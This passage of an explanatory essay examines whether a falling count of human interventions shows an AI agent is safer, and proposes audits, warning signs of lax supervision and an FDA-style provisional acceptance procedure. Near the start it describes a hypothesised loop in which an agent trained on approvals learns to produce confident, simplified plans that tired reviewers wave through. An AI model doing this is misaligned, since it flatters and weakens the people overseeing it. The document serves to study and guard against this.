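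Training can lower the count even if nobody intends it to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve plans quickly, and the developer trains the agent on those approvals as signs of success. The agent then learns to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and users check its plans even less carefully.

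This position paper bases its case for the loop on research into related problems, such as chatbots that flatter their users, rather than on an experiment with agents. The loop is plausible enough that a developer should avoid rewarding an agent for approvals or a low intervention count, at least without independently checking how carefully people reviewed its actions.

Teams can also weaken a sound rule by trying again until they pass. In Schultzberg's customer-support example, a change that barely reaches the shipping threshold has a 10% chance of failing to improve the outcome. The average for all shipped changes is about 5%, because many are well above the threshold. If engineers adjust each change until it barely passes and then stop, the average rises towards 10%. It could exceed 10% if they rerun a noisy test until they get a lucky result.

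### Losing the harm data

Once a company ships releases with good counts without checking them for harm, it measures harm only in the other releases. In Schultzberg's example, a support team ships the changes with the largest gains in the evaluation score without testing them, so it never learns how they affected users. Schultzberg proves that no analysis of the tested changes can show whether this rule is working, because their results could look the same whatever share of the shipped changes is failing.

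In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a team considers 150 changes per period, and the link between score and outcome breaks in the seventh period. After that, gains in the true score beyond 2 points make the outcome worse, as might happen if engineers had learned to raise the grader's score without helping users. The team ships about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them fail to improve the outcome, although the rule was supposed to limit that risk to 10%. A monitor that watches only the A/B-tested changes is practically useless for detecting the break, because it does so in 1.7% of runs and raises a false alarm beforehand in 4.7%.

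The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random share of the changes that would have shipped without one. The selection must be random because engineers might otherwise pick the changes they feel surest about. When the simulated team audited 40% of these changes, the same kind of monitor detected the break in 96% of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods. The team shipped 23 harmful changes per run after the break, down from 59. An audit doesn't have to delay a release, since most users can have the new version while a small group stays on the old one for comparison.

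The 40% rate comes from one invented set of numbers, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate open. A lower rate mostly means waiting longer to find a problem. A company with few releases needs a high rate, because otherwise it will have almost no audit results. Suppose it ships 20 releases a year based on the count and audits a quarter of them. Even if 31% of its releases were bad and every audit gave the right answer, the chance that all five audited releases looked fine would still be about one in six.

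With intervention counts, companies fail to measure harm for the releases where interventions fall the most. They most need harm data on these releases, because some will be real improvements and others will have led supervisors to stop paying attention.

### How many sessions to audit

Each audit also has to include enough sessions. Suppose that when a company validated its count, it found a harm rate of 1 per 1,000 sessions, with fairly mild harm included, and it now wants to know if the rate has doubled. It draws sessions at random, regardless of whether anyone intervened, and reviewers check each one for harm.

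If harms are independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. In 13,000 sessions, the company should expect 13 harms at the old rate and 26 at the doubled rate. If it raises an alarm at 20 or more harms, then

$$P(X \ge 20 \mid \text{mean } 13) \approx 0.04 \qquad\qquad P(X \ge 20 \mid \text{mean } 26) \approx 0.90$$

The company would therefore have a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of noticing if harm doubled. If it only needs to notice a tripling, about 4,000 sessions are enough, with the alarm set at 8 harms. Detecting a doubling in an A/B test between two releases takes more sessions, roughly 25,000 in each arm, because the old release's rate is then uncertain too.

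At ten minutes per session, reviewing 13,000 sessions takes about 2,200 hours, more than a year's work for one person. With 100,000 sessions a month, the company could audit 13% of them and have an answer in a month, or audit 1% and wait 13 months. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the company would need to review 1.3 million sessions, which is too many for people to read. It would have to search all its sessions automatically for signs of serious harm, or audit milder harm as a second surrogate.

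Repeated checks also add to the risk of a false alarm. Four such audits a year have about a 16% chance of producing at least one, and checking a running total every day would produce more. Schultzberg's monitor uses a sequential test, which lets a team check after every result while keeping the total risk of a false alarm within a fixed limit. That limit is only approximate, because the team has to estimate the expected results from its own past data.

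### Signs that supervision is getting worse

Audits are slow, so it helps to watch for more easily measured signs that people are catching fewer failures. Mitchell and colleagues propose most of the signs in this table.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree with the agent less often on unchanged tasks | The agent has improved | Reviewers of agent-written code approved more of it as they gained experience |
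| People approve faster, or take no longer over complicated actions than simple ones | Practice, or a clearer display | No test as a warning of missed harm |
| A larger share of failures comes to light late | The team has become better at finding old failures | No test as a warning of missed harm |
| People catch fewer planted failures | The planted failures have become harder to spot | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session |

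Mitchell and colleagues took these signs from research on people who work with other automated systems and did not test them on agents. They also suggest a sign they present as new, which is whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Planted failures have the best support. The paper cites research on airport baggage screening, where images of threats projected into the X-rays help measure screeners' performance. No study seems to have checked whether a change in any of these signs predicts more harm from an agent.

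When people disagree with an agent less often, a team can check whether the agent or the reviewers changed by recording a set of the agent's actions and showing the same recordings to a comparable group of reviewers every few months. If later groups object to fewer of these actions, the agent can't be the reason. For failures discovered late, the team should count only those found within the same window for every release, such as 90 days. Otherwise the newest release will tend to look best because its failures have had less time to surface.

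People can game these signs too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law. A reviewer who knows that managers track approval times can leave a request open while doing something else.

Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that overseeing agents wears down people's ability to oversee them, but this is less certain than they suggest. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often per turn than beginners do, so they haven't simply stopped watching. But they also approve more actions automatically, and nobody has measured whether they catch a larger or smaller share of the harm.

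### Accelerated approval as a model

Validating a count requires so much harm data that some companies will want to use the count before they finish validating it. The FDA has handled a similar problem since 1992 through accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market based on a surrogate. It approved the PI3K inhibitors for relapsed lymphoma this way. The drug's maker must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the maker doesn't carry it out properly.

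*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 approved uses of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 61% had regular approval, 19% had been withdrawn, and 20% were still pending. The median time was 3.1 years to regular approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Withdrawals took a median of 7.3 years if no confirmatory trial was under way when the FDA approved the drug.

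The FDA sometimes grants a drug regular approval without a trial showing that it benefits patients. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* describes a study of 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After at least five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Some conversions in the wider study relied on another surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, and one drug received regular approval even though its confirmatory trial was negative.

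Good results also tend to arrive first. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, confirmatory trials that showed high clinical benefit took a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others. An early tally therefore overstates the programme's success, and a long delay is some evidence against a drug.

*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that trials were past their deadline for 18 of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many other studies the FDA ordered after approval are behind schedule or overdue.

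Some companies had not finalised a protocol or enrolled any patients more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. Congress strengthened the rules in 2022. The FDA can now require a trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and can set enrolment targets and a completion date (FDA Law Blog, 2025). Companies must also report their progress about every 180 days, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

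The FDA can withdraw approval for one use of a drug without banning the drug. On 30 September 2026 it withdrew its accelerated approval of Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy, because the confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that a separate approval of Zepzelca as maintenance treatment remains in place.

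#### Was early access worth it?

The strongest evidence for accelerated approval is the years of life it has given patients. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. They estimated that early access to 90 uses of cancer drugs gave these patients about 76,000 extra years of life, or roughly five months each on average. To, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, found that most of the solid-tumour drugs they studied had better outcomes in ordinary care than existing treatments. Most of the researchers on this second study work for Genentech, a drug company, and patients in ordinary care are not randomly assigned to treatments.

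The benefits were very uneven. Three approvals produced 68% of the extra years of life in Naci and colleagues' estimate. More than half of the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% received them for uses that later lost approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

The case for acting before harm data are available is weaker for most agents than for cancer drugs. A developer who waits usually loses time and revenue, while a cancer patient may die before a trial ends. On the other hand, a developer can often replace a bad release within hours, whereas some cancer drugs stayed on the market for years before their approval ended. A company can reasonably accept a count provisionally if it can reverse the release and would find out soon enough that it needed to.

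Surrogates can also stay in use long after the decision that first relied on them. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Confirming Hope* describes how the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2016 because it slightly raised the level of a muscle protein. The FDA then approved three similar drugs using the same surrogate. When the memo appeared, no completed study had confirmed that any of the four helped patients. The federation recommends that the FDA review its surrogates every year and retire those that the evidence doesn't support.

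### A procedure for provisional acceptance

A regulator or safety team could accept an intervention count on similar terms. The numbers below continue the example of a harm rate of 1 per 1,000 sessions. Nobody has tested this procedure on agents, so a team would have to adjust the figures.

1. Define the scope. State which agent, tasks, users and decisions the count covers. For example, the count might cover small updates for existing users under current supervision. It would not then cover riskier tasks or the removal of supervisors.
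2. Start the audits before anyone relies on the count. A promise to begin later isn't enough, as the FDA's experience with confirmatory trials shows.
3. Set an expiry date, such as 12 months. Renew the acceptance only if the new harm data support it, and don't extend it because an audit is late.
4. Fix the audit rate. In the first year, the team might run an A/B test on a random half of the releases that would otherwise ship on the count alone, and review 13,000 random sessions each quarter. The reviews would occupy four or five people full-time. The reviewers should not benefit from the release, and they should not know its intervention count.
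5. Agree on what suspends the count. The triggers could be 20 harms in a quarterly audit, a clear fall in the share of planted failures that people catch, an audit more than a month overdue, or evidence that staff have relabelled interventions. During a suspension, the team measures harm directly before it ships any release. The agent itself can stay in use unless the audit has found harm serious enough to withdraw it.
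6. List the changes that require revalidation. These should include a new model, new tools or access rights, a redesigned approval screen, different default permissions, a new group of users, any training that rewards the agent for approvals, and a new definition of an intervention. Even an update that only makes the agent faster can lower the count, so the team should at least measure a new baseline before it compares later releases with earlier ones.
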